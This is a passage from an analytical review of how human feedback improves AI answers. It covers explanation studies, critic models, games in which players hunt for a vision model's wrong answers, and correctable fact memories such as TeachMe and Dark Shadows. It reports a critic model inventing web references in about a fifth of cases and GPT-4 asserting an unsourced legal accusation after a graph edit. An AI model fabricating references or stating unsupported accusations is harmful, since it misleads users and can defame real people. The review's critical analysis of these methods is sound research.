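| Nothing | 69.17% | 0.31 |
| Generated summary of the answer | 74.17% | 0.30 |
| Generated explanation | 81.67% | 0.71 |
| Human explanation | 88.33% | 0.80 |

Agreement here is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two workers put the answers in the same order and about 0 when their ratings are unrelated.

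The summary is a useful control because, as Li and colleagues suggest, any accompanying text may make people think harder about the answer. That could explain why even a summary raised accuracy. Accuracy was higher with the generated explanations (81.67%) than with the summary (74.17%), but the difference is only nine judgements out of 120 and could easily be chance. The 15-judgement advantage over showing nothing is more convincing.

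A larger problem is that the explanations often state the verdict. One begins "This answer is irrelevant to the question" and another "This answer is excellent because". A worker who copied these verdicts without checking the passage would be accurate whenever the model had correctly predicted the earlier rating. The 81.67% could therefore mostly measure how well the model predicts ratings.

The human explanations are tied even more closely to the standard of correctness, because Li and colleagues drew them from the same feedback records as the ratings. New workers were reading reasons written by the people whose judgement they had to match. If an earlier worker had misunderstood the passage, a new worker who repeated the mistake would count as accurate, and one who noticed it would count as wrong. High agreement doesn't show that workers were right either, because a misleading explanation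 can lead them all to the same wrong conclusion, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

The test would have been stronger with a condition that showed workers only the verdict. If a verdict such as "This answer is irrelevant" had helped as much as the full explanation, the reasons would have added nothing. It would also have helped to include explanations with wrong verdicts and measure how often workers rejected them, since people can rely too much on explanations.

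*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a way to test whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output, adjusting for explanations that give away the answer. The method separates explanations that are enough by themselves to predict the output from those that aren't, measures the benefit in each group and averages the two results equally. Suppose 50 of the 60 explanations in FeedbackQA gave away the rating and raised accuracy by 24 points, while the other ten had no effect. The ordinary average gain would be 20 points, but the adjusted gain would be 12.

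A good explanation can give away the verdict, since a good reason for rejecting an answer often makes the verdict obvious. But *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) questions whether averaging the groups solves the problem, especially when trivial explanations reveal the answer. It proposes instead to give a student explanations during learning and withhold them during the test. A similar test for FeedbackQA could have workers study explained answers and then judge new ones without explanations. Any improvement would show that they had learned something about judging answers, because they would have no verdict to copy.

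Another option is to check which error an explanation identifies. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024) compared generated comments on summaries with people's explanations of why particular sentences conflicted with the source document. It distinguished comments that described the same error from those that described a different one or none. This tests the reasons more directly than checking whether a reader accepts the verdict.

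### Written feedback on generated answers

If a user comments "this leaves out the testing rules", a retrieval system can do little except choose another passage, while a language model can rewrite the answer. But early language models often failed to follow such comments. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested this by asking versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence. Only the largest, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded more than a negligible share of the time.

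Several later systems use a critic, a separate model that writes comments on an answer so that a model can revise it. *RL4F* (2023) trained only the critic and left the answering model unchanged, much as FeedbackQA did with its reranker. The critic learned first from example critiques and then through reinforcement learning on the task, which tailored its comments to the model that used them.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA applied the idea on a much larger scale. For *HelpSteer3*, they collected written feedback from more than 7,000 people and had other annotators edit the answers in response. They then trained one model to write feedback and another to make the edits. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests scored by an LLM judge, the system raised an existing model's score from 85.0 to 87.0.

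Wang and colleagues tested whether the feedback mattered by training an editor without it. That editor scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, while an otherwise similar editor that received feedback scored 86.4. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, the editor without feedback scored higher, at 67.4 against 64.4. Feedback may therefore help mainly with difficult requests, although the margins of error on Arena Hard overlap.

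Wang and colleagues also asked people to compare the original model with a larger version of the system, which generated several answers and many comments. Of the 44 requests with valid comparisons, people rated the larger system's answer better on 16, worse on seven, and about equal on the rest. Factuality was one of their main reasons for preferring it, but this was their opinion, not a separate fact-check.

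Critics can also hallucinate. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) asked experts in seven fields to mark and explain faults in human and GPT-4 answers to 698 questions. The answers scored well for factuality but often left out important information, so the critic trained on the experts' comments learned to look for omissions. It invented web references in about 20% of test cases, probably because it was imitating references in those comments. Generating 20 comments and choosing the one most consistent with the others reduced the rate to about 10%.

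The critic's specific comments added little to a simple request for improvement. On questions from ELI5, an automatic error detector flagged 22.93% of the original answers. Asking a model to make the answers more complete and accurate reduced this to 6.06%, and giving it the critic's comments reduced it to 3.81%, so the general request achieved nearly nine-tenths of the reduction. People strongly preferred the answers revised with the critic's comments to the original answers, but they did not compare them with the answers revised after the general request.

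Written feedback can also change the answering model itself. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model answer a question, receive a critique and revise its answer. They then trained the model to be more likely to give good revisions as first answers, so it didn't need a critique after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts improved the revisions but barely changed the first answers. The critiques came from another model, and the tests covered puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, so the results don't show whether the method makes answers more factual.

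While a system is being trained on feedback, it can repeat an error that someone has already reported. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes PatchRAG, a system that avoids this delay by storing each correction with its question and supporting evidence. When a similar question arrives, PatchRAG retrieves the correction and adds it to the model's input. Its average score on three question-answering datasets rose from 52.6 to 62.3, compared with a rise from 52.5 to 57.3 for a system fine-tuned on the feedback.

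The corrections in this test were ideal, since Bang and colleagues made them from paraphrased benchmark questions with known answers and chose questions that matched those in the test. They also tried less helpful feedback on Natural Questions, where PatchRAG had scored 36.2 before the corrections. With the right answer and automatically retrieved evidence, it scored 49.2. When the right answer was only implicit in a long explanation, it scored 34.7, and when the answer was missing, 33.2. Many of FeedbackQA's comments also lacked the answer, since a worker could write that a passage didn't answer the question without knowing the answer.

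## A game that rewards players for finding wrong answers

Paid raters usually judge answers to questions that the developers chose. Some researchers have instead built games in which players write their own questions and try to find ones that a model answers wrongly. This directs players' effort towards the model's mistakes, and points or rankings give them a reason to keep playing.

In *Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning*, Yadav, Tomar and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players asked a model about photographs and reported its false answers. An answer that counted two boats in a photograph of one, for example, would be a hallucination. Their company, Fraction AI, ran the game inside the messaging app Telegram, where it attracted more than 50,000 players within weeks. They call the method gamified adversarial prompting (GAP), "adversarial" because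 players try to make the model fail.

People who earn points for reporting errors have a reason to report errors that don't exist, so every game of this kind needs a way to check its players.

### Earlier games

In *Challenge AI's Mind*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2018) paid crowdworkers to write sentences that would fool a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. A worker typed a sentence, saw the label and pressed a button marked "I win" if the label was wrong. Sarcasm such as "30 minutes to get a cup of tea, very good job" might fool the classifier. Workers earned 5 cents for each success, plus another 5 cents if the sentence belonged to a type the developers had requested.

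At least five other people judged each claimed success, and hidden test questions weeded out careless judges. According to these judges, 183 of the 555 sentences that workers wrote fooled the classifier. Because the system collected only errors, one developer who tried it couldn't tell whether the classifier failed on 99% of sentences about a given subject or on fewer than 1%.

In *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021), players tried to fool one another instead of a model. One player wrote a true or false claim based on a Wikipedia page. Another player, the voter, saw two claims and had to pick the false one. The voter could earn up to 120 points for a correct choice, but lost points to the writer as time passed and with each piece of evidence requested. If the voter chose wrongly, neither player received any of these points. Writers therefore did best with claims that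 were difficult but possible to check.

Voters chose wrongly 20.4% of the time. Eisenschlos and colleagues also trained a classifier to judge the claims without any evidence, which should do little better than chance unless the wording reveals the answer. It was right on 61.9% of the game's claims, compared with 79.1% for FEVER, an earlier dataset written by crowdworkers. FEVER's false claims include "Toy Story is incapable of being a film", and the phrase "incapable of" is a strong clue. The game's claims had fewer such clues, but the game may not be the reason, because its players were Google employees and used a tool that highlighted words that made a claim easy to match to its evidence.

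*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) used a model as the opponent in a game. Players wrote yes/no questions, such as whether a playing card can cut soft cheese, and marked the model's answers as right or wrong. A question the model got wrong earned 5 points, plus 4 for each of two suggested phrases the player used. A question it got right earned 3. Other players then checked the questions. The player who wrote a question lost 3 points if it was bad and 2 if the final answer differed from their own. In one check out of ten, the researchers already knew the answer, and a checker who got it wrong lost a point.

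Small changes to the game affected what players wrote. In the ten days after Talmor and colleagues introduced a chart of each player's performance, players beat the model 35% of the time, up from 26.8% in the previous ten days. The researchers later began to notify players about rejected questions and introduced the 3-point penalty. Checkers then agreed with the players who wrote the questions 4.8 percentage points more often, but the questions became easier. The best model's accuracy on them rose from 66% to almost 70%, because players avoided questions that might confuse the checkers.

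The published penalties also look too small to discourage lying. A player who used both phrases and falsely claimed that the model was wrong would gain 13 points, then lose 2 when the checkers disagreed. The player would end up with 11 points, unless the game also took back the original award. An honest report would earn 3. But Talmor and colleagues also filtered the questions. They kept those from only 351 of the 2,537 players, chosen partly for their accuracy as checkers, and used about a tenth of all the questions written.

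Other games vary the number of attempts or who plays. In *WinoGAViL* (2022), a picture-based game, players had only one chance to trick the model, so the results depended less on that particular model's weaknesses. In a game from *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025), models both ask and answer the questions, so the game can expose errors without human players. The model asking the question gains a point if its opponent answers incorrectly and loses one if the opponent is right.

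### A session of gamified adversarial prompting

A GAP session contains ten photographs, and the player has up to 120 seconds for each. The player asks a question that the model might get wrong, reads the answer and marks it "correct" or "wrong". After marking it "correct", the player can ask another question. The next photograph appears when the player marks an answer "wrong" or runs out of time.

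Five of the photographs are simple and five are harder, but players don't know this. The simple ones initially came from a set of 1,000 photographs with at most two objects each. Yadav and colleagues chose photographs that the model had described completely and without errors, so it should answer most questions about them correctly. The harder photographs show more complicated scenes, perhaps with several people and difficult lighting.

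On the simple photographs, the software sometimes secretly instructs the model to give a slightly wrong answer. Suppose a photograph shows the Port Ellery lighthouse and one boat, and a player asks how many boats there are. Following the instruction, the model answers "two". A player who marks this "wrong" earns 20 points for catching the planted error.

Many labelling projects check labellers with questions that have known answers, but GAP can't prepare such questions because players write their own. Planting an error solves this problem because the answer should then be false, whatever the player asked.

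Players earn nothing on the harder photographs, because nobody knows yet whether the model's answers about them are true. They still have a reason to be careful, since any photograph might count. Yadav and colleagues took this idea from reCAPTCHA, a web security test in which people typed one word whose spelling was already known and one that software had failed to read.

Players lose no points for a false report, but it ends their turn on that photograph, so the scoring rewards patience and accuracy. If half of all answers on simple photographs contained planted errors, a player who always marked the first answer "wrong" would average 50 points per session. A player who asked up to three questions per photograph and recognised every planted error would average 87.5, because at least one of three answers would contain an error seven times in eight.

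GAP doesn't reward difficult questions, although the developers want them. A player who asks how many boats there are earns as much as one who asks something obscure, and can spot a planted error more easily. In CommonsenseQA 2.0, players earned more when the model made a genuine mistake. GAP players were told to look for genuine mistakes, but their points depended only on the planted ones.

High-ranking players could win cash prizes of $150, and the company promised future rewards in cryptocurrency. Almost 70% of accounts didn't play in a typical week, and Yadav and colleagues suspect that some of these were bots set up to qualify for the rewards. The figure of 50,000 players therefore probably overstates how many people took part.

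### Estimating whether a "wrong" mark is right

Yadav and colleagues use players' results on simple photographs to estimate how likely a "wrong" mark is to be right:

trust = (h × p) / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of answers with planted errors, h is the share of planted errors that the player marks "wrong", and f is the share of other answers that the player marks "wrong". The numerator represents correct reports and the denominator all reports. The formula holds if the model is wrong whenever it receives the hidden instruction and right otherwise, which should be nearly true for simple photographs.

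Suppose half the answers contain planted errors and a player catches 80% of them. Correct reports then make up 40% of all answers. If the player also wrongly reports 10% of the answers without planted errors, mistaken reports make up another 5%. The estimated share of the player's reports that are correct is then 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. A question about a harder photograph is kept only if this estimate exceeds 0.8, so this player's questions would qualify.

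| Player | Planted errors caught | False alarms | Estimated trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 0.89 | Keep the question |
| Hasty | 80% | 30% | 0.73 | Drop the question |
| Marks every answer "wrong" | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | Drop the question |

The estimate may be unreliable for people who have played only once. Each simple photograph produces at most one "wrong" mark, so a session provides no more than five. Someone whose marks are right only 60% of the time would still get all five right about 8% of the time.

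Small samples could also explain why so many players were either very accurate or very inaccurate. About 35% of players were correct at least 90% of the time when they marked an answer "wrong", while about 26% were correct at most 10% of the time. Yadav and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the game has the right level of difficulty. But a player who has marked only one answer "wrong" must score either 0% or 100%, so many players would fall at the extremes even if their abilities were similar.

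### Applying the estimate to harder photographs

The formula measures trust on simple photographs, but the developers need to know which reports to believe on harder ones. Yadav and colleagues assume that a "wrong" mark is equally likely to be correct on both. That assumption can fail even if the player is equally careful on both, because the chance that a mark is correct also depends on how often the model makes mistakes. If the model is nearly always right, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false reports for each real error.

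The table below shows hypothetical results at different error rates. The first column of results is for the careful player described above. The second is for the same player if the harder photographs are more confusing, so that the player catches only 60% of errors and raises false alarms on 20% of correct answers.

| Model's error rate on harder photographs | Player equally accurate | Player less accurate |
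|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| One third | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The game's estimate would be 0.89 in every case. If the model were wrong on only 20% of questions, a third of the careful player's reports would be false alarms, or more than half if the photographs also made the player less accurate. If the model were wrong on 80% of questions, the estimate would be too low. Genuine mistakes may also be easier or harder to notice than the subtle ones the model makes on request.

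Players might also learn to recognise the harder photographs and rush through them, since they earn no points there. Yadav and colleagues report that manual checks found no sign of this, but they give no figures. Once a harder photograph has produced more than ten useful questions and the model has trained on them, the game moves it into the simple set. This makes the two sets look more alike, but it relies on the model having learned enough about the photograph.

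A direct test would be to check a sample of reported answers against the photographs and count the false ones. Fraction AI's staff later wrote correct answers to thousands of the questions, so they could have made this comparison, but Yadav and colleagues report no such count.

### Training on the players' questions

Yadav and colleagues selected 3,683 questions that passed the 0.8 threshold, using 2,683 for training and 1,000 for testing. Unlike players of Dark Shadows, who correct the facts a model answers from, these players had only reported that the model was wrong, so trained staff wrote the right answers. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then edited the answers to correct errors and make them clearer. Since it processes only text, it couldn't check them against the photographs.

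The company used these answers to fine-tune MiniCPM-Llama3-V-2.5-8B, the small model that players had questioned. It also fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2-VL to find out whether the questions were useful for models that players hadn't tried to fool.

| Test | MiniCPM | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP test questions | 0.147 → 0.477 | 0.169 → 0.285 | 0.207 → 0.250 |
| HallusionBench | 59.93 → 60.25 | 61.62 → 62.99 | 68.77 → 68.77 |
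| LLaVA Bench | 87.9 → 82.2 | 52.6 → 57.9 | 76.7 → 83.6 |
| RealWorldQA | 0.634 → 0.609 | 0.626 → 0.616 | 0.699 → 0.690 |
| MM-Vet | 51.4 → 51.8 | 51.1 → 52.4 | 62.9 → 65.0 |

MiniCPM's score on the game's own questions more than tripled, from 0.147 to 0.477. The exact gain is uncertain because Yadav and colleagues also report it as 0.300, which matches the final score of 0.447 in their main text. GPT-4V, a much larger model, scored 0.637 without this training.

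An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the staff's answer, checking whether the model had correctly identified objects and their position, number and colour. The judge was given both answers but not the photograph or the question, so a true answer could lose marks for including different details from the staff's. The same process produced the training and test answers, so some of MiniCPM's gain may have come from learning the staff's writing style.

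The same photographs may also have appeared in both the training and test sets. Talmor and colleagues used different suggested topics in the two sets, and Eisenschlos and colleagues did the same with Wikipedia pages. Yadav and colleagues describe no similar precaution for photographs.

MiniCPM's low initial score is some indirect evidence that players' reports were reliable. If more than 15% of the test questions had been false alarms to which the model gave perfect answers, its average score should have exceeded 0.15. But the two Qwen models started almost as low, at 0.169 and 0.207, even though players hadn't chosen the questions based on those models' mistakes. The questions may have been difficult for small models, or the judge may have been too strict, in which case it would also have hidden false alarms by giving low scores to some correct answers.

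The results on other benchmarks are mixed. MiniCPM improved on six of ten and got worse on four, including a 5.7-point drop on LLaVA Bench. On HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations about images, it gained only 0.32 points. The smaller Qwen model gained 1.37 and the larger one didn't change. All three models did worse on RealWorldQA. Yadav and colleagues don't report repeated training runs or margins of error, so the smallest differences could easily be due to chance.

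Yadav and colleagues describe these results as evidence that the training improves models more generally. The Qwen results give some support for this, since the smaller model improved on nine of the ten outside benchmarks and the larger one on seven. But MiniCPM, the model whose errors the players had found, improved greatly only on questions from the game, and there is little evidence that it hallucinated less elsewhere.

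### Comparisons with ordinary data collection

The experiment doesn't show how much the game contributed. Yadav and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on ordinary questions about the same photographs, answered by the same staff. Such a model might have improved just as much, because the staff would have supplied the correct information either way.

They argue mathematically that training on questions a model gets wrong should produce larger changes to its weights, and therefore greater improvement across all questions. But the fall on LLaVA Bench may be an example of how such changes can damage existing abilities.

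Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested the value of such questions more directly, without a game. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either to fool a model (adversarial questions) or in the ordinary way. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied set of tests from outside the training data. GAP's results for MiniCPM look somewhat similar, with a large gain on adversarial questions and mixed results elsewhere.

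*Models in the Loop* (2021) found a more favourable result. Training on questions written to fool a model improved performance on difficult tests and new subjects, with only a slight loss on standard questions. More training data, or a mix of adversarial and ordinary questions, might reduce that loss. Both training sets in this comparison were fairly small, so the benefit may differ at a larger scale.

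Games may also make questions cheaper to collect. Talmor and colleagues put the average cost of a question in CommonsenseQA 2.0 at $0.17, about half the $0.33 for its predecessor, which was collected without a game. It isn't clear whether the $0.17 is per question written or per question kept, which matters because players wrote about ten questions for every one in the final dataset. The two datasets also contain different types of questions.

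Evidence on whether games make people more careful is limited. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026) compared labelling sessions with and without a leaderboard and a shared progress display. Students sorted webcam pictures of Mount Fuji by how clearly the mountain was visible. About one picture in ten already had a reference label, which let the researchers compare the sessions.

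In the two most similar sessions, both remote, the median student worked for 118 minutes with the game features and 95 minutes without them. Both groups labelled pictures at about the same speed, and their labels exactly matched the reference labels 50% of the time with the game and 51% without it. The students weren't randomly assigned, and the session with the game was open for longer, so the game may not explain the extra time. But the result fits an earlier finding by Mekler and colleagues, which Bible and colleagues cite, that game features increased the amount of work but not its quality.

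*From Players to Participants* (2026) takes a more positive view of quality. It cites Poženel and colleagues (2022), who found that turning tasks into a game raised agreement between raters from poor to moderate. Greater agreement may mean that people paid more attention but, as with FeedbackQA, it doesn't show that they were right. Reference labels can also be unreliable. The person who had labelled Bible and colleagues' reference pictures looked at 232 of them again three months later, and 54% of the labels changed.

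## TeachMe and Dark Shadows, where people correct the facts a model answers from

Fraction AI used its players' reports to fine-tune a model, so nobody can find an individual correction in the model's weights or delete it. Two other projects left the model's weights unchanged, showed people the facts behind an answer, and stored their corrections separately for the model to use. TeachMe, a question-answering system from the Allen Institute for AI, presents each answer as a short argument that the user can correct. Dark Shadows, a detective game from Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Dallas, asks players to correct a network of facts taken from press releases about human trafficking.

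If a stored correction is wrong, however, the model may rely on it in later answers.

### How TeachMe builds an answer

TeachMe is for users who ask questions they already know the answers to, as a teacher would. It turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "A magnet can attract a penny" or "A magnet cannot attract a penny" (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022, *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*). For each statement, a language model with 11 billion parameters writes premises, which are sentences that together should imply the statement.

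The model then answers whether each premise is true, and the system discards the argument if any answer is no. The model also judges whether the premises imply the statement. The system scores the remaining arguments and gives the answer whose argument scores highest.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues call these explanations faithful because the answer follows from them. This claim has some basis, since the argument's score decides which answer the user sees, whereas GopherCite chose its quote after writing its claim. But an argument can score highly without making sense. For example, TeachMe correctly answered that dunes and castles can be made of the same material. Its premises were that some birds live in forests, some rabbits live in forests, and some dunes and castles can be made of the same material. The last premise only repeats the answer, so the argument doesn't show why the model accepted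 it.

### One correction, two questions

A user who disagrees with an answer can mark a premise as false, add a missing fact, approve a fact that the model had rejected, or reject the step from the premises to the conclusion. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues give this example:

| Question | Premises | Answer | User's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a magnet attract a penny? | Magnets attract magnetic metals. A penny is magnetic metal. | Yes | Adds "A penny is made of copper" |
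| Same question, second attempt | A penny is copper. Magnets attract copper. | Yes | Marks the premise about magnets and copper as false |
| Same question, third attempt | A penny is copper. Magnets do not attract copper. | No | Accepts |
| Can a magnet attract a copper pan? | A copper pan is copper. Magnets do not attract copper. | No | Accepts |

The fact about pennies wasn't enough to fix the answer, because the model also treated "magnets attract copper" as true. A user who saw only "yes" couldn't have found this second mistake.

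TeachMe stores the corrections as ordinary English sentences. For each new question, a keyword search retrieves up to five of them, and TeachMe adds these to the model's input. For each possible answer, the model must then write one argument beginning with each retrieved sentence and one that can begin with anything, so a question with four possible answers can produce 24 arguments. The question about the pan retrieves the earlier correction because both contain words such as "magnet" and "copper". Corrections influence the answer without determining it, because the model can still reject an argument that begins with a user's fact.

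Even the correction about pennies isn't always true. British pennies minted since 1992 are copper-plated steel, so a magnet attracts them. The stored sentence doesn't specify a country or date, so an American user's correction would give a British user the wrong answer. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues recognise that facts in the memory may conflict because users assume different contexts, contradict themselves or disagree with one another. TeachMe can't resolve these conflicts, although users can delete a stored fact.

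### Feedback from a simulated user

To test TeachMe on a large number of questions, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues replaced the user with a program. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and QuaRTz, which typically require the model to combine several facts. Each question came with premises for the right answer, written by crowdworkers, with the most important one labeled. Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, the program added the labeled premise to the memory. TeachMe then answered new questions, 500 from OpenBookQA and 557 from QuaRTz, without further feedback.

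| System | OpenBookQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|
| Model answering directly, without premises | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| TeachMe before feedback | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| TeachMe after feedback | 77.0% | 75.9% |

Feedback raised TeachMe's accuracy by 4.4 points on OpenBookQA and 2.3 on QuaRTz, two question sets with established answers. Before feedback, TeachMe was less accurate than the same model answering directly, so part of the gain only made up for that. With feedback, it was 1.8 points more accurate than direct answering on both sets.

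The memory also made some right answers wrong. On OpenBookQA, 74 answers changed from wrong to right, but the total number of right answers rose by only 22, so about 52 must have changed from right to wrong.

Some of the new right answers were also lucky. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 of the 74. In 28 cases, the argument used the labelled premise or another relevant fact. In ten, it used only a remotely related fact. One of these started from the premise that the mantle is a layer of the Earth to explain that a decaying log enriches the earth. In the other 12, an irrelevant fact happened to lead to the right answer. The researchers concluded that about three-quarters of the 50 resulted from good reasoning, which is generous because it includes the ten that used a remotely related fact.

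TeachMe still got some questions wrong, most often because it failed to find a fact already in its memory. This caused 27 of the 50 failures that the researchers examined. For example, when asked which of four animals was warm-blooded, TeachMe chose the toad instead of the skunk because its search missed the stored fact that mammals are warm-blooded. In another 12 cases, the memory lacked the necessary fact. The remaining 11 failures came from poor arguments or poor scoring.

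The simulated user was an ideal teacher that always supplied a true and relevant fact. Many test questions relied on the same facts as the training questions, and the researchers redivided QuaRTz to ensure this overlap. The results therefore show that a correction can help with a different question about the same fact, not that TeachMe becomes more accurate in general.

Correcting only the wrong answers required feedback on about 30% of the training questions (25% according to the paper's abstract) and came within about one percentage point of the accuracy achieved by supplying a fact for every question.

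### Feedback from eight people

The second experiment used eight people from the researchers' organisation. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues chose 31 OpenBookQA questions that relied on five facts and gave TeachMe particular trouble. Each person taught the system using one question about each fact. This took 19 minutes on average, with 2.7 corrections or additions per question. People mostly supplied new facts, and only 12% of their actions marked a premise as false.

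After the teaching, TeachMe answered 97% of the five training questions correctly. On the other 26 questions, which the users had not seen, its accuracy rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight users, 41 of the 208 answers changed from wrong to right and seven changed from right to wrong.

A user's true fact could still cause an error. One person taught TeachMe that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate. The system retrieved this fact for a question about which animal uses gills, and the irrelevant sentence changed the scores just enough to switch the answer from salmon to penguins.

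The 17-point rise is much larger than the gains in the simulation, but it comes from a small set of questions chosen because TeachMe did badly on them, which left more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to spoil. The memory corrected about 32% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 9% of the right ones. If the same rates applied to the full OpenBookQA test, where TeachMe started at 72.6%, accuracy would rise by only about 2.4 points.

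Some answers might also have changed with irrelevant facts in the memory. About 20% of the corrected answers that the researchers analysed had bad arguments that happened to score well. A comparison using a memory filled with true but unrelated sentences would have shown how much of the gain came from what people taught.

A memory of facts is less suited to correcting a habit, such as identifying a seabird by the water behind it. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked 26 non-experts to describe what an image classifier's misclassified pictures had in common, such as a "water background". Software found the pictures that matched each description and changed how much they counted when the classifier was retrained. Accuracy on the worst-performing groups of pictures rose by an average of 17.1%. Retraining changed the classifier's weights, so deleting a bad description afterwards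 would not undo its effect.

### Knowledge graphs and GAME-KG

TeachMe's memory is a list of sentences, whereas a knowledge graph stores facts as named links between entities, such as people, places and laws. "Port Ellery lighthouse, opened in, 1878" is one link. Software can give a language model the relevant part of a graph along with a question, and a reader can then inspect the links the model had available.

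Software can build a graph by extracting entities and relationships from documents, but it makes mistakes and misses connections that a person would infer. Buongiorno and Clark (2024), in *A Framework for Leveraging Human Computation Gaming to Enhance Knowledge Graphs*, propose using video games to correct both problems. Their framework, GAME-KG, has six steps:

1. Developers choose the documents.
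2. Software extracts the entities and the relationships between them.
3. The software builds a graph, and a language model uses the same material to write a fictional story.
4. The developers select parts of the graph for players to examine.
5. They put those parts and the story into the game.
6. The game collects players' changes, gives each one a weight and can remove links with low weights.

For the fourth step, the software can compare numerical representations of the entities. A link may be wrong if the entities it connects have very different representations, and a link may be missing if two unlinked entities have similar ones. This comparison only helps decide where players should look, since two people can appear in similar passages without having met.

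Dark Shadows applies the framework to US Justice Department press releases about human trafficking. GPT-4 turns part of the graph into a fictional case briefing, with instructions to keep the original relationships. Players drag entities from the briefing onto an evidence board and draw links between them. They do this to advance the story, whereas players of GAP earn points for catching planted errors.

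SMU announced the project with the example of a program that mistakes a victim called Madison for the city where the crime happened. A player could use the context to correct this. The game mixes up first names and surnames to protect people's privacy. Its developers intend investigators to use the game's data but make their own decisions.

### The published test

Buongiorno and Clark report one question from their test with GPT-4, about which law an accomplice in a trafficking case had broken. The original graph contained no link between the accomplice and a law, and GPT-4 replied, as instructed, that it could not find the necessary knowledge. A person then added a link indicating that the accomplice had violated the Mann Act, and GPT-4 answered "The Mann Act" when given the revised graph.

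GPT-4 gave a different answer without the new link, which is fairly good evidence that the link determined the answer. This supports SMU's claim that the graph lets people trace the information behind an answer. But the comparison doesn't measure how often GPT-4 made mistakes before or after the change, or show that the new answer was true. The paper also attributes the link only to "a human", who may not have been playing the game. Buongiorno and Clark call the work preliminary research in their four-page published version, *Leveraging Gaming to Enhance Knowledge Graphs for Explainable Generative AI Applications* (2024).

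### A human-approved link without a source

The Mann Act is a US federal law against prostitution and unlawful sexual activity that involve interstate or foreign travel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sex Trafficking*. The press release behind the graph stated that the main offender had broken this law by taking a victim across state lines, but not that the accomplice had broken it too. Buongiorno and Clark present the new link as implicit knowledge, meaning something a reader can infer from the text and background knowledge.

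The inference may be correct, because helping someone commit this crime can itself be a crime. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Self-proclaimed “Mayor of Bissonnet” sentenced to 10 years for sex crimes*, a man was sentenced to prison for aiding and abetting the transportation of a woman across state lines for prostitution, among other offences, though he had pleaded guilty. An accomplice's role and offence can also differ from the main offender's. The Department also describes a case against a family trafficking ring in which two of the defendant's siblings pleaded guilty to sex trafficking and another to a Mann Act violation.

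To support the link, an investigator would need to know what the accomplice did and, ideally, whether a court convicted them of it. Buongiorno and Clark don't identify the release they used. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memphis Man Sentenced for Interstate Transportation for Purpose of Prostitution* covers the main offender's guilty plea and ten-year sentence but doesn't mention an accomplice.

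Before the edit, GPT-4 correctly declined to answer a question that the graph couldn't settle. Afterwards, it stated as fact that a real person had broken a federal law. This answer was grounded in the edited graph, which no longer matched the press release. Buongiorno and Clark warn that a false claim that someone broke the law could be harmful. The graph makes such a claim easier to find, but people may also be less inclined to question it when it appears as a tidy, human-approved link.

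A more cautious graph would record that the person was an accomplice to the main offender, which the source supports, and leave out the law. Alternatively, it could include the inference with a label such as "suggested by a player, no source". GPT-4 could then write that the accomplice might have violated the Mann Act, but that the press release doesn't establish this.

### Agreement among players

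GAME-KG would keep a link only if it had enough weight, so it would probably drop a single player's odd suggestion. Agreement between players should work well for mistakes they can recognise from the briefing, such as treating Madison as a city. It is less likely to catch the accomplice link, because players who assume that an accomplice broke the same law as the main offender will all make the same mistake.

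Suppose the game keeps a link when more than half the players suggest it. If each player independently has a 30% chance of suggesting a false link, a group of five will keep it about 16% of the time and a group of 25 about 2%. But if the assumption is so natural that each player has a 70% chance of suggesting the link, five players will keep it about 84% of the time and 25 players about 98%, so adding players makes the error more likely to survive.

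Players also can't look up the charges against the real person, because they see a fictional briefing with altered names. If GPT-4 accidentally changes a relationship when it writes the story, players may agree on something that is true in the story but false in the actual case. Buongiorno and Clark don't report a check for this, though they call for research into the biases that people might add to a graph.

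Court records would provide a better check than more votes. The developers could include cases whose charges they knew and count how often players linked someone to a law that the person was never charged with breaking. Someone with access to the original documents could also review every link between a person and a crime, however many players had approved it.

Later accounts of Dark Shadows focus more on storytelling. SMU's *Research to Fight Human Trafficking* describes it as a testbed for stories generated by language models and gives no figures for the accuracy of the game's graph. According to Buongiorno, Klinkert and colleagues, the first version collected feedback to help a model identify speakers, places and events, and the second added characters that players can talk to freely.

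### Editable memories since 2024

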